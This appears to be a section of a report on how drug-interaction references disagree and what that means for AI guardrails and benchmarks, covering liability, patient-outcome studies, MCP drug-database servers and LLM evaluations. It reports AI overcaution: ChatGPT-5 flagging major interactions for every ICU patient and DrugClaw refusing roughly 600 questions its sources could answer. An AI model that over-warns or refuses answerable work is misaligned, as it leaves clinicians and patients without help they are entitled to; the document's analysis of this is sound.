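References also cover different national markets. Enalaprilat, an injected blood pressure drug, is not available in Britain or France. When Kontsioti and colleagues collected their data, manufacturers had stopped selling the painkiller ketorolac in France and the antidepressant maprotiline in Britain. Micromedex covered some drugs that American patients could no longer get or that the FDA had never approved. Differences in coverage explain only part of the disagreement, since much of it remained when the researchers compared only the ingredients that the references had in common.

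Update dates matter because most comparisons use a single copy of each reference. The French agency revises the Thesaurus once a year, so a new finding may not appear in it for months. A revision can also remove a disagreement over severity, as the 2020 edition did for paroxetine with tramadol.

### Which conflicts are real

Some apparent conflicts come from how researchers match names and scales. Kontsioti and colleagues merged metoprolol tartrate with metoprolol succinate, two salts of the same beta blocker, which would otherwise have counted as different drugs. They also dropped pairs with names too general to match, such as "insulins", which left any real interactions in those entries out of the comparison.

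Matching the references' rating scales is harder. *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients*, a study of the class of antidepressants that includes paroxetine, treats "major" in Micromedex as equivalent to D in Lexicomp, and "moderate" as equivalent to C. But "major" describes the outcome and C describes the action to take, so both could be correct for an interaction that could be fatal but is manageable with regular blood tests. The study would count this as a disagreement, which would lower its kappa.

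A conflict is real if two editors give incompatible advice about the same ingredients, at the same dose and by the same route, when the same evidence is available to both. Amiodarone with clopidogrel looks like one, since the advice ranged from avoiding the pair to doing nothing. Some omissions also look like real differences in judgement or oversights. For instance, the BNF covers British medicines and includes both flecainide and propafenone, two drugs for abnormal heart rhythms, but it had no entry for the combination.

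### The legal incentive to list too much

A company may fear that if it leaves out a pair of drugs, a patient harmed by the combination will sue. An unnecessary warning looks safer for the company, although doctors start to ignore alerts when there are too many. Ridgely and Greenberg report in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012) that lawyers were advising American software vendors along these lines, and that the vendors responded with "massively over-inclusive" warnings. Citing a 2011 analysis by Kesselheim and colleagues, they add that vendors' contracts stopped hospitals from changing the severity levels of warnings. Kesselheim, a Boston physician, told HealthExec that most systems don't separate urgent information from trivial (*Alert fatigue is one of CDS' shortcomings*).

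Ridgely and Greenberg found little sign of the lawsuits that vendors feared. They searched a national database of jury verdicts and settlements for drug interactions and got 22 results, six to eight of them malpractice claims about an interaction. A search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. They found no appeal court precedent on drug interactions, and no court had yet applied product liability, the law on defective products, to computer software. In two cases, courts found doctors liable after they failed to consider printed drug warnings, which suggests that the greater risk lay with the prescriber.

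A single case can still change behaviour. Libby Zion died in a New York hospital in the 1980s. Her family alleged that a drug interaction had killed her, and a jury found her doctors negligent. The case set no precedent, but it led to limits on the working hours of trainee doctors.

Too many warnings could also create liability. Ridgely and Greenberg suggest that a patient's lawyer might call an alert system defective if it gives so many warnings that doctors cannot use it. They say it is unclear which risk is greater for vendors.

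They discuss five remedies: a national list endorsed by experts, FDA approval that would block injury claims under state law, a requirement in federal payment rules, federal certification of the list, and a law to protect clinicians who use it. Their analysis describes American law in early 2012, and Congress has since narrowed the FDA option. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is no longer legally a medical device, provided that the clinician can review the basis for the advice. Such software doesn't need FDA approval, so it can't gain protection from injury claims that way. The Act does not settle whether a publisher is liable for a pair it leaves out.

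The legal incentive can explain only part of the disagreement. Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that it makes commercial references longer, but their percentages imply that, for the shared ingredients, Micromedex, the only commercial reference of the three, listed about 18,000 pairs and the BNF about 33,000. The incentive also can't easily explain why Micromedex would produce almost six times as many alerts as First DataBank, since both are commercial products sold in the United States.

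### What happens to patients

Patel and Beckett scored each reference by how often it matched the majority. Micromedex scored highest, at 70%, and Clinical Pharmacology lowest, at 35%. But the majority can be wrong, and the first reference to correct an outdated warning would lose points for it. Counting the patients who come to harm is a better test.

Van Staa and colleagues tried this with the health records of English patients aged 65 to 100. They started with 2,051 BNF interactions between antibiotics and other drugs, many of them rated severe, and had enough data to analyse 51 for their main outcome. They compared 121,546 patients who entered hospital with a likely drug reaction to 638,238 similar patients who did not. They used the odds ratio, which is above 1 if the admitted patients were more likely to have taken the drugs.

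For 38 of the 51 pairs, patients who took both drugs had significantly higher odds of admission than patients who took neither, with an average odds ratio of 3.96. But patients who take an antibiotic usually have an infection, which can itself put them in hospital, and antibiotics have their own side effects. Compared with patients who took only the antibiotic, those who took both had an average odds ratio of 1.38, and the increase remained significant for only nine pairs. Allowing for the separate effects of both drugs reduced the average to 1.02, so combining them typically added almost no risk of admission.

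| Combination | Odds ratio against neither drug | Odds ratio against the antibiotic alone (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Flucloxacillin with atorvastatin | 2.58 | 1.00 (0.86–1.17) |
| Amoxicillin with warfarin | 1.97 | 0.98 (0.69–1.38) |
| Clarithromycin with digoxin | 3.62 | 1.39 (1.05–1.86) |
| Erythromycin with digoxin | 6.07 | 2.71 (1.84–3.98) |
| Ciprofloxacin with diclofenac | 11.42 | 2.70 (1.79–4.08) |

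The BNF cites only anecdotal evidence for the interaction between digoxin and clarithromycin or erythromycin, yet the increase persisted in this comparison. It disappeared when the researchers counted all emergency admissions instead of only those likely caused by drug reactions, so even this result is mixed.

A combination can be dangerous even if the drugs do not amplify each other. Van Staa and colleagues also studied drugs that the BNF lists as harmful to the kidneys. The odds ratio for admission with kidney failure was 2.55 for patients on one such drug, 6.00 for two and 10.44 for three or more. The researchers found no sign of amplification, but the risks still accumulated. Outcome data cannot settle whether a reference should list these combinations, because that depends on whether its editor includes cumulative harms or only amplified ones.

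Laval and colleagues looked for harm among the 4,543 children in their study, 195 of whom received at least one drug combination that the software flagged as contraindicated. Among the 709 flags, they found one confirmed adverse reaction, a change in heart rhythm in a child who took the sedating drugs cyamemazine and hydroxyzine.

The blood test results were less reassuring. Potassium was too high in 21% of the 236 cases where the combination could raise it. With aspirin and an anticoagulant, blood clotted too slowly in 16 of 33 cases according to the paper's text, but in eight according to its table. One of these children had gastrointestinal bleeding. The same 33 flags did not meet the official dose condition, so a guardrail that applied the rule exactly would have let them pass. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the abnormal results the combinations caused.

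*Drug Related Problems among Older Inpatients at a Tertiary Care Setting* also reports many flags and little harm. Among its 357 patients, the pair flagged most often was amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, and simvastatin. Taking them together can cause muscle damage, but the researchers saw no harmful outcomes from the combination.

Other researchers have started with patients who had already had an adverse reaction. *Adverse drug reactions caused by drug-drug interactions* covers reports to the Croatian medicines agency from 2005 to 2008. Of 1,209 reports that involved more than one drug, 468 contained a potential interaction, but an interaction had caused the reaction in only 94 of those, or about one in five.

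*Adverse drug reactions and correlations with drug–drug interactions* describes a similar study of reports from 2011 to 2020. It attributes 105 reactions to interactions, and only six of those reactions involved a pair rated X, meaning the combination should be avoided. The X ratings could still be right. Doctors may have rarely prescribed those pairs because of the warnings, and the reports do not show how many patients took them safely.

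None of these results shows which reference predicts harm best. Van Staa and colleagues tested only interactions from the BNF, and Laval and colleagues only the French rules. To find out, researchers would have to check the same patients against several references and then count the injuries.

### Why the outcome evidence is thin

Serious harm from most pairs is rare, so a small study can easily miss it. If a study follows *n* patients and none comes to harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Three hundred uneventful cases are therefore compatible with a risk of 1 in 100, which would be alarming for a fatal outcome. In the heart ward that Laval and colleagues studied, the software flagged domperidone with escitalopram 13 times, and no harm followed. Even if each flag was for a different child, the true risk could be about 20%. (The simple formula overstates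 the risk for such small numbers.)

Warnings and monitoring also make it harder to tell how dangerous a drug pair is. The most common software in English general practices shows a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs whose interaction the BNF rates as severe. Doctors who proceed may choose lower-risk patients or order extra tests. If few of those patients come to harm, it's unclear whether the warning was unnecessary or effective.

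Risk also varies with the dose and the patient. A study that averages its results across all patients can miss a serious danger to people with failing kidneys, and a study of frail patients can exaggerate the danger to others. *Understanding and preventing drug–drug and drug–gene interactions* (2014) notes that no decision-support system of the time could predict how severe an interaction would be in a given patient.

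The data sources have gaps too. Hospital records miss people who die suddenly from an abnormal heart rhythm before reaching hospital, as van Staa and colleagues acknowledge. Voluntary reports of adverse reactions include only people who came to harm, so researchers cannot use these reports to calculate a risk without knowing how many others took the same drugs.

### Attempts at a common method

In 2015, Scheife and colleagues published a workgroup's consensus recommendations for making interaction evidence easier to compare. According to Kontsioti and colleagues, the workgroup wanted editors to search for evidence systematically and proposed DRIVE, an instrument for judging whether the evidence for an interaction is sufficient. If two editors used the same search and the same instrument, their remaining disagreements would be easier to trace.

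The Drug Interaction Probability Scale is used only to judge whether an interaction caused one patient's reaction. Its ten questions include whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug suspected of causing the interaction, and whether something else could explain it. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* gives an example that scores 6, which is "probable" on the bands in *The Risk of Drug Interactions in Older Primary Care Patients* (below 2 is doubtful, 2 to 4 is possible and 5 to 8 is probable). The scale can make case reports more reliable, but it can't show how often a combination causes harm. It also gives a point for earlier credible reports, so newly discovered interactions tend to score lower.

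Other proposals concern what an entry should contain. *Quality Indicators of Pharmaceutical Care for Integrative Healthcare* describes how Floor-Schreudering and colleagues convened a panel of 23 experts, who agreed on 15 elements for a standard report. These elements include the quality of the evidence, the factors that make a patient susceptible, and when to start and stop managing the risk.

*A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions* (2021) proposes ten items. It lists seriousness separately from the recommended action, which would prevent some of the false conflicts between scales. It also includes conditions such as dose or route, and how often exposed patients are harmed. Editors could fill in that last item for few drug pairs because little outcome evidence exists.

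Publishers had not adopted a common standard by the early 2020s. The 2021 proposal, published six years after Scheife and colleagues' recommendations, starts from the lack of a standard model for managing and sharing interaction evidence. In 2022, Kontsioti and colleagues were still calling for consistent definitions of severity and evidence, and van Staa and colleagues said publishers should make the evidence public before adding a warning.

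## Rely on one reference

Without a common standard, the simplest way to deal with conflicting references is to license one and follow it. The guardrail then checks only that reference's ratings against its own threshold. In 2026 the publishers of three major American drug databases began offering this arrangement to developers of AI agents.

### The case for a single editor

Studies of the same drug pair often conflict. With one reference, the publisher's pharmacists and doctors decide which studies to believe before the AI system queries the reference. *The knowledge layer imperative*, from Micromedex's publisher, Merative, tells buyers to ask how quickly a clinician resolves a conflict between a new study and existing guidance. It warns that developers who combine several narrow sources "create fragmentation and inconsistency".

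First Databank's publisher, FDB, promises AI agents "trusted, current, accountable medication intelligence" (FDB, 2026). In practice, that accountability means a pharmacist who finds a wrong entry has one publisher to tell, and a correction reaches every customer. Legal accountability is weaker, since Ridgely and Greenberg found in 2012 that no court had applied product liability to software.

A single reference also has a single scale. "Major" has one definition for every pair, and nobody has to decide whether it corresponds to Lexicomp's D. Christian Hartman, a Wolters Kluwer vice president, makes a related point in Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health pushes deeper into agentic AI to tackle medication workflows*, saying that "accuracy and consistency are essential" because these systems can affect medication decisions at scale. A consistent scale may still be coarse. A guardrail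 that acted on the top two classes in Micromedex would flag nearly every drug that Micromedex lists with paroxetine.

The strongest argument for relying on one reference is that it makes accidents easier to investigate. Suppose a patient on paroxetine receives tramadol and develops serotonin syndrome. Investigators need to know whether the drug list was wrong, the reference had no entry, the rating fell below the threshold, or the AI system did not act on a warning. If the guardrail used one dated edition, they can run the same drugs through it again and see where the check failed. With several references, they would need the right edition of each and the rule that combined them.

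### Servers for AI agents

An AI agent can query a drug database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in 2024. The database's publisher runs a server with tools for tasks such as looking up a medicine or screening a list of drugs for interactions. The agent sends a request, and the server returns the relevant content as structured data. For paroxetine with tramadol, the response might have separate fields for the ingredients, severity rating, likely effect and management advice. The agent uses those fields to write an answer or choose an action.

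Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced a server for its Medi-Span database in February. First Databank followed with a server called MedProof (Pennic, 2026, *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge*). DrugBank has built one too (ITEA 4, *DrugBank GraphQL API and MCP Server for Biomedical Data Integration*).

| Database | Publisher | Access to the server, as announced |
|---|---|---|
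| Medi-Span | Wolters Kluwer | Selected developers, from February 2026 |
| First Databank | FDB | General availability, April 2026 |
| Micromedex | Merative | Limited early access |
| DrugBank | DrugBank | Limited release, with general release planned for the third quarter of 2026 |

Hartman named screening for interactions and duplicate treatments as one of the first likely uses of the Medi-Span server. Artera, whose AI agents answer patients' questions about appointments and prescriptions, is an early MedProof customer. HLTH's *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge* (2026) reports that Artera is using MedProof to extend its agents across three of the main American hospital record systems, so patients at hospitals with different software could get answers from the same reference. Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription-renewal programme, also uses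 First Databank.

A server alone does not make an agent's behaviour reproducible. In Artera's *MCP Explained* (2026), Josh Young, First Databank's vice president of technology, says that "the agent really gets to decide when it needs to use the tool". Young presents this as an advantage in conversations that nobody can script, but it is a weakness in a safety check, because an agent handling a refill might look up the dose and never check for interactions. Builders can avoid this by having the guardrail itself query the database before every action that involves a drug.

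Two agents can also query the same database and get different results. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several AI systems how many reports of nausea with the heart drug atenolol were in FAERS, the FDA's collection of adverse event reports. The correct number was 7,618. One agent answered 0 and another answered 5,016,555, which was the total for all drugs. Both had skipped the step that converts the drug's name to the form FAERS requires.

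Frequent updates create another problem for investigators. Merative describes its content as "meticulously updated daily", so a query repeated six months after an accident may return a different entry. A dated local copy avoids this but goes out of date, as the 2019 Thesaurus did for paroxetine with tramadol. Wolters Kluwer points out that an MCP server can log every request and the data it returned. An investigator with that log would not need to repeat the query. The log also has to record the drug list and the threshold, which belong to the guardrail, not the publisher.

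### When two agents use different vendors

One patient may now deal with several AI systems. A hospital's system might check an order against one database, a clinic's telephone agent might use another, and the patient may also have an AI assistant. Pennic (2026) reports in *athenahealth Launches athenaPatient MCP to Bridge Official Patient Records into Anthropic’s Claude* that since November 2026 subscribers to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, have been able to connect it to their official records at athenahealth, a medical software company.

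MCP standardises how these agents ask for information, but each publisher still writes its own entries, so the results might differ. In the data from Fung and colleagues, Micromedex produced 145 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions. At least 120 of those would have had no match in First Databank, even if every First Databank alert had a match in Micromedex. The data are from 2017 or earlier, and both companies have since revised their databases.

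The agents could also give opposite instructions. Lexicomp and Micromedex give conflicting advice on amiodarone and clopidogrel, so an agent using Lexicomp could approve the order in the morning, and one using Micromedex could tell the patient that afternoon not to take the drugs together. A worried patient might then stop taking clopidogrel, which prevents clots. Both logs would show a correct lookup, and neither would record the disagreement.

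The brand on the screen does not always show which reference an agent uses. EBSCO planned to build Micromedex content into the answers from its own AI tool, according to Knowledgespeak's *Dyna AI to integrate medication dosing and safety data into DynaMedex workflow*. Wolters Kluwer publishes both Medi-Span and Lexidrug, the current name for Lexicomp. *Wolters Kluwer Health Partners with Epic to Deliver Integrated Clinical Content Solutions* (Pennic, 2026) describes a deal that offers both to rural hospitals and community health centres through their record software. A hospital that buys from one vendor could therefore have two references, and its prescribers might read one while its AI agent queries the other.

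A hospital can require every AI system it buys to use the same reference, but it can't require this of a pharmacy, another hospital or an assistant the patient has chosen.

### Ranking sources by authority

A builder who wants more than one source can still have a single authority by ranking them. When two sources conflict, the guardrail uses the higher-ranked one.

Wang and colleagues provide a ranking of this kind. Their system, DrugClaw, is a group of cooperating AI agents that answers drug questions from 57 approved data tools. Their test, DrugAudit, has 3,772 questions and grades both the answer and the sources it cites. A citation scores 1.0 if it is to a regulator's record or a peer-reviewed source, 0.7 if it is to a curated database such as DrugBank, and 0.5 if it is to an aggregator, which compiles material from other sources. An answer's score is the average over its citations.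 An answer that cited an FDA label, DrugBank and the aggregator SIDER would score (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.73.

DrugClaw averaged 0.918 on this measure. The next best system averaged 0.817, and it was a language model with no access to any database. A model can name an FDA label from memory without having read it, so a high score shows what kind of source an answer names, but not that the source supports the answer. (DrugAudit has separate measures for that.)

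DrugClaw came first with all three sets of weights, leading its best rival on the overall index by 11.9 points with the published weights, 8.7 with equal weights and 14.3 with a steeper scale. This offers limited reassurance, because the weighted score makes up only 15% of the index. This comparison also tests the order of the systems, not whether higher-ranked sources are more often right.

DrugAudit uses its weights to grade citations, and a builder would have to turn them into a rule for settling conflicts. Such a rule works well when one source copies another. For example, SIDER extracts side effects from drug labels, so a conflict with the current label probably comes from an old copy or an extraction error, and the rule should favor the label.

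The rule can't settle a conflict between sources with the same score. An FDA label that warns against a pair and a later peer-reviewed study that finds no added harm would both score 1.0. Wang and colleagues don't list Micromedex, Lexicomp or the BNF at any level. All three would probably count as curated databases and score 0.7, so the ranking would not resolve the disagreement over amiodarone with clopidogrel. The builder would need a second rule, such as following the newer source or the stricter one.

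Ranking sources can also favour the wrong one. In late 2019, a check that ranked regulators first would have used the French Thesaurus's rating for paroxetine with tramadol and let the pair pass. The French agency raised that rating the next year. The weights measure how close a source is to the original record rather than how strong its evidence is. FAERS gets the full 1.0 because it is a regulator's primary record, although its reports can't show how often a drug causes harm. LiverTox, a reference on liver damage from drugs, gets 0.5.

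DrugClaw has no rule for choosing between contradictory records. One of its agents scores each draft answer from 0 to 1 on whether the evidence is sufficient. The score combines coverage, completeness, source quality, consistency and usefulness, and a contradiction lowers the consistency part. If the total is below 0.7, the system tries again, and after two attempts it searches the web. Because the agent returns only the total, good coverage could hide a contradiction. The web search ran for 24% of the DrugAudit questions. For those questions, 62% of the citations were grounded in the expected sources or answer, compared with 88% for the others.

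Ranking sources also helps little when only one of them lists a pair, as was the case for most pairs in Kontsioti and colleagues' comparison. The builder must decide whether a missing entry in a high-ranking source overrules a warning in a lower one. If it does, the guardrail repeats every omission in the top source. If it doesn't, any source can trigger a warning, and the ranking affects only how serious the warning is.

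### When the reference has no entry

The main weakness of relying on one reference is that it may omit interactions. Of the pairs that Kontsioti and colleagues found among shared ingredients, the BNF had no entry for about a quarter, the Thesaurus for more than half and Micromedex for about 60%. Many of the missing pairs have only weak evidence behind them, so these figures are not rates of missed interactions. But the pairs missing from the BNF include flecainide with propafenone, which a guardrail that relied on the BNF would not have flagged.

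An empty result can also come from a failed lookup. Wang and colleagues asked agents whether Prednisone Intensol, a brand of the steroid prednisone, was in the FDA's register of approved drugs. It was, but one agent reported finding no matching records and answered no. In an interaction check, the same mistake would make a pair of drugs with a listed interaction look safe.

In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) measured how often different kinds of text mention a drug's contraindications, the conditions that rule out its use. The antibiotic ciprofloxacin, for example, is unsafe for people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. For each of 472 drugs, the researchers took three contraindications and three diseases the drug treats from a medical database, then searched for each by name in Wikipedia, research abstracts in PubMed and FDA labels.

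| Text searched | Uses named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 22.3% | 11.0% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed summaries | 30.5% | 17.2% |
| FDA label, relevant section only | 19.1% | 2.6% |
| Whole FDA label | 23.7% | 22.9% |
| All of these | 34.0% | 26.7% |

Wikipedia and the research summaries mentioned uses about twice as often as limits, even though half of the PubMed searches were specifically for harms and contraindications. Whole FDA labels mentioned both about equally often. Nearly all of the limits on the labels were outside the "Contraindications" section, in parts such as the warnings, so a guardrail that read only that section would miss them.

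These results partly support the publishers. Merative contrasts its database with a model that learned about drugs from "package inserts and Wikipedia", and Rayeed and colleagues confirm that Wikipedia is a poor source of limits. Package inserts, which are the FDA labels, are much better, but even whole labels listed fewer than a quarter of the contraindications. The real coverage is probably higher, because the medical database often lists a subtype, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, where a label lists only the general disease. The study covers drugs and diseases, and Rayeed and colleagues leave interactions between drugs to future work.

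Rayeed and colleagues then gave three small open language models multiple-choice questions about contraindications, along with a passage from either Wikipedia and PubMed or the FDA label. When the label named the condition, switching to it raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8%. When it didn't, accuracy fell by 4.9 points from 17.1%. Current models would score higher, but they couldn't get a missing fact from the passage either. They recommend that when the text doesn't address the question, the system should decline to answer and tell the user which source it checked.

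For drug interactions, that advice is hard to follow literally. A guardrail that declined whenever the BNF had no entry would decline for 86% of the possible pairs among Kontsioti and colleagues' shared ingredients. A system that declines too readily also leaves answerable questions unanswered. In its faster mode, DrugClaw refused 41% of the DrugAudit questions, or about 1,550, although the correct answer was "no data" for only 917. So at least 600 of its refusals were probably on questions its sources could answer. Wang and colleagues report that 91% of the refusals were right, but that figure excludes every refusal for which the grading model gave no usable verdict.

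A more practical option is to change the message to "No interaction listed in this edition of the BNF", which is accurate and lets the order proceed. Saying "safe" or "good to go" treats a missing entry as evidence that the drugs are safe together. The guardrail should also separately report any drug it could not match to an ingredient in the reference.

### Managing one set of gaps

Supporters of this policy can reply that every reference has gaps and that one known set of gaps is easier to manage than several. A hospital can list the combinations that worry its pharmacists most, check them against its chosen reference and add local rules for any that are missing. Fung and colleagues' results suggest that few local rules could be needed, since all three databases they studied covered nearly every alert from the US government's list.

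FDB, for example, sells AlertSpace, which lets hospitals customise alerts from its database and compare their results with those of other hospitals. This is a change from the restrictive contracts that Ridgely and Greenberg described. But a hospital that adds or removes warnings is also editing the reference, so it shares accountability with the publisher if a patient is harmed by a drug pair whose entry it changed.

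The reply also overstates the trouble with using several references. They partly fill each other's gaps, because a drug pair missing from one may be in another. The extra work comes from handling several scales, naming systems and update schedules.

More importantly, a gap is manageable only if someone has found it, and no one can find a reference's omissions by checking that reference alone. The hospital has to compare it with other references, published studies or records of patients who came to harm. A builder who relies on one reference during each check therefore still needs others for the audit, and needs to repeat the audit as the reference changes. Testing the AI system won't find the gaps if the test's correct answers come from the same reference, because the test will count a failure to flag a missing drug pair as correct.

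## Testing AI systems against a disputed answer key

Researchers usually test an AI system's drug interaction warnings against an answer key, a set of labels they treat as correct. Many keys come from a single drug reference, or from several that the researchers merged without reporting conflicts. The score then measures how closely the system matches those references, so the system can lose marks for a warning that another reference supports.

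A warning counts as a "false alarm" in these tests if the answer key doesn't support it. The tests don't follow patients, so they can't show whether the drug combination would have harmed anyone.

### A perfect copy with a poor score

The 107 pairs that Shareef and colleagues found in Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com show how much the key can matter. Micromedex rates 65 of these pairs major, and Lexicomp rates 17 major. Suppose a model copies Micromedex exactly, and a researcher scores it with Lexicomp as the key. Even if all 17 of Lexicomp's major pairs are among the model's 65, the other 48 count as false alarms. Precision, the share of the model's warnings that the key supports, can't exceed 26%:

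precision ≤ 17 / 65 ≈ 0.26

The examples that Shareef and colleagues published narrow the range. Lexicomp rates spironolactone with valsartan as major but Micromedex rates it as moderate, so at most 16 pairs are major in both. All three references rate ten pairs as major, and only Micromedex and Lexicomp rate apixaban with diltiazem as major, so at least 11 pairs are major in both. The model's precision is therefore between 17% and 25%.

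The same reasoning gives ranges for other combinations of model and key. Recall is the share of the key's major pairs that the model also labels major.

| Model copies | Answer key | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micromedex | Micromedex | 100% | 100% |
| Micromedex | Lexicomp | 17–25% | 65–94% |
| Micromedex | Drugs.com | 18–34% | 50–92% |
| Lexicomp | Micromedex | 65–94% | 17–25% |
| Lexicomp | Drugs.com | 65–94% | 46–67% |

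Two models each reproduce a professionally edited reference without error, one copying Micromedex and the other Lexicomp. The Micromedex copy still looks far too cautious when graded against Lexicomp, and the Lexicomp copy appears to miss at least three quarters of the major interactions when graded against Micromedex.

### ChatGPT-5 in intensive care

*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) used UpToDate, a subscription reference for doctors, as its answer key. UpToDate's interaction checker uses the same lettered categories as Lexicomp. The study covered 101 intensive-care patients, taking about eight drugs each, at a Turkish hospital on one day in September 2025. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5 each patient's drug list, without doses or test results, and asked it to report only interactions in category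 D (major) or X (contraindicated).

The model produced 726 alerts. UpToDate placed only 11% of them in the two categories that the researchers had asked for:

| UpToDate category | Alerts from ChatGPT-5 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| X (avoid) | 21 | 3% |
| D (consider changing therapy) | 59 | 8% |
| C (monitor) | 262 | 36% |
| B (no action) | 35 | 5% |
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48% |

The model also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rated D.

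For the alerts in categories B and C, the model and UpToDate both report an interaction but rate its severity differently. A lookup in Micromedex might have produced a similar pattern, since Micromedex rates many more pairs as major than Lexicomp does.

The 349 alerts with no UpToDate entry are harder to interpret. The model classified 323 of them as major and 26 as contraindicated. Ceylan and colleagues did not check them in another reference or have experts review them. Some may be hallucinated, and others may be real interactions that UpToDate omits. In the anticoagulant study, 561 of the 1,143 pairs were missing from Lexicomp but listed in Micromedex, Drugs.com or both. A missing entry in one reference is therefore weak evidence that an alert is wrong.

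Some of the 349 may also have arisen because the researchers' prompt to ChatGPT-5 left out an exception. The researchers did not count deliberate combinations, such as two or three drugs for blood pressure or epilepsy, as interactions.

The study's headline figures are a sensitivity of 69.8% and a specificity of 52.4%. The researchers calculated them after excluding the 17 patients who had no D or X interaction in UpToDate, and they treated D as the positive result and X as the negative one. The figures therefore only compare which letter each system assigned. They don't show, as readers would normally assume, that the model found about 70% of the dangerous interactions and correctly left about half of the safe cases alone.

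The figures also appear to be mislabelled. UpToDate gave 54 of the remaining 84 patients a D, and the model agreed on 44, so its sensitivity was 81.5%. The paper reports that number as the positive predictive value, or precision. The patient counts are doubtful too. The paper gives a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which can't be right if 84 of the 101 patients had at least one.

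ChatGPT-5 reported at least one D or X interaction for all 101 patients, including the 17 for whom UpToDate had none. A model that warns about everyone can't help doctors decide whom to worry about, whichever reference is right. Ceylan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Tayeb and colleagues, whose answer key was a consensus of experts using a scale based on Lexicomp. In that study's 500 dental cases, ChatGPT-5 had a sensitivity of 98.0% for D and X interactions but a specificity of only 56.7%. This suggests that the model really was overcautious, although the 349 unlisted alerts can't show by how much.

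### Lettered categories as the key

*Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* (Blotske, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from Lexidrug, formerly Lexicomp. The researchers wrote 750 scenarios, and three pharmacists reviewed each one and settled disagreements by consensus. The models tested were GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B, all much weaker than current ones.

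In 250 of the scenarios, the model received two drugs and a proposed category and had to decide whether the category was right. The researchers presented each pair once with the correct category and once with a random wrong one. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was Llama's 59.7%. A model that accepted every category would have scored 66.7%, because its recall would have been 100% and its precision 50%.

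The models did much better when they only had to find the interaction:

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | MedGemma-27B | Llama 3 70B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two drugs interacts with a third | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% | 50% |
| Find the interacting pair among four to six drugs | 71.3% | 80.0% | 68.6% | 7–17% |

Blotske and colleagues think that asking for the exact category probably contributed to the low scores on the first task. But references also often disagree on the category. If an AI system put amiodarone with clopidogrel in category X, its answer would be wrong under a key based on Lexicomp, even though Micromedex advises avoiding the pair. The scoring also gives no credit for near misses, so confusing C with D lowers the score as much as confusing A with X.

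The longer lists depend less on severity ratings and more on which interactions the reference leaves out. Six drugs form 15 pairs, and the key treats one as interacting and the other 14 as safe. If another reference lists one of those 14 as interacting, a model that picks it gets no credit for a defensible answer.

The pharmacists' review made the scenarios more clinically relevant. But it settled disagreements among three people, and the labels still came from one reference. Blotske and colleagues acknowledge that other references may have "slightly different categorizations". "Slightly" is an understatement, since the three references in the anticoagulant study differed on the severity of most of the pairs they shared.

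They also note that rule-based software such as Lexidrug has "perfect performance in the identification of DDIs [drug-drug interactions] housed within their database", which is true by definition. Lexidrug supplied the labels for their test, so it would score close to 100%, but an equally careful reference would not.

Earlier tests of chatbots had the same limitation. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one study that scored four chatbots against Micromedex and found accuracies from 47% to 79%. Another compared Google's Bard with Lexicomp and found almost no agreement on severity, with a kappa of 0.02. In the anticoagulant study, Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com reached a kappa of only 0.16 among themselves. Bard did worse than the references did with each other, but their disagreement made a perfect kappa an unrealistic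 target.

The answer key can come from an examination instead of a drug database. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, tested five models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists and scored them against the official answers. This avoids relying directly on one database, but the scores still depend on how the examiners resolved any conflicts between their sources.

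### Keys merged from several sources

Researchers can fill gaps in a key by merging sources, but they then need a rule for conflicts. Without one, the key can contain contradictory or misleading labels, as Blotske and colleagues describe in DDI-Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 interactions from DrugBank and research abstracts. The corpus labels aspirin with other anti-inflammatory painkillers as "no relation" or "advise", depending on the article. It also labels warfarin and Coumadin as having no relation, although Coumadin is a brand of warfarin. Such labels can test whether a model interprets a particular text correctly, but they are a poor test of whether it can identify dangerous drug combinations.

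Khosravi and colleagues built MedGuardBench by merging two sources, Drugs.com and DrugBank. It has 5,001 invented scenarios about 87 common drugs. Each scenario describes a patient and a proposed prescription, which the answer key labels safe or unsafe. Drug interactions are the most common risk, with 1,226 scenarios. For each drug, the researchers gave Claude the relevant documents from both sources and asked it to list the documented risks and write scenarios based on them.

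Their prompt has no rule for cases where the two documents conflict. It tells Claude to mark a risk only when it is "decisive" for the prescription, so Claude had to settle any conflict itself. The prompt specifies 28 columns of data for each scenario, but none for recording a conflict.

The prompt also treats some missing warnings as evidence of safety. To make the safe scenarios harder, the researchers asked for near misses, including cases where the patient takes a close relative of a drug known to interact and neither document has a warning about that relative. This is a good test when the two drugs interact differently, as clarithromycin and azithromycin do. But the warning may also be missing because the editors overlooked the drug.

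Under such a key, a guardrail could be marked wrong for flagging a prescription that combines atorvastatin with the anticoagulant dabigatran. Micromedex rates this interaction major and advises avoiding the pair, while Drugs.com and Lexicomp rate it minor and advise no action. If Claude followed Drugs.com and labeled the prescription safe, a warning from a guardrail that followed Micromedex would be scored as a false alarm.

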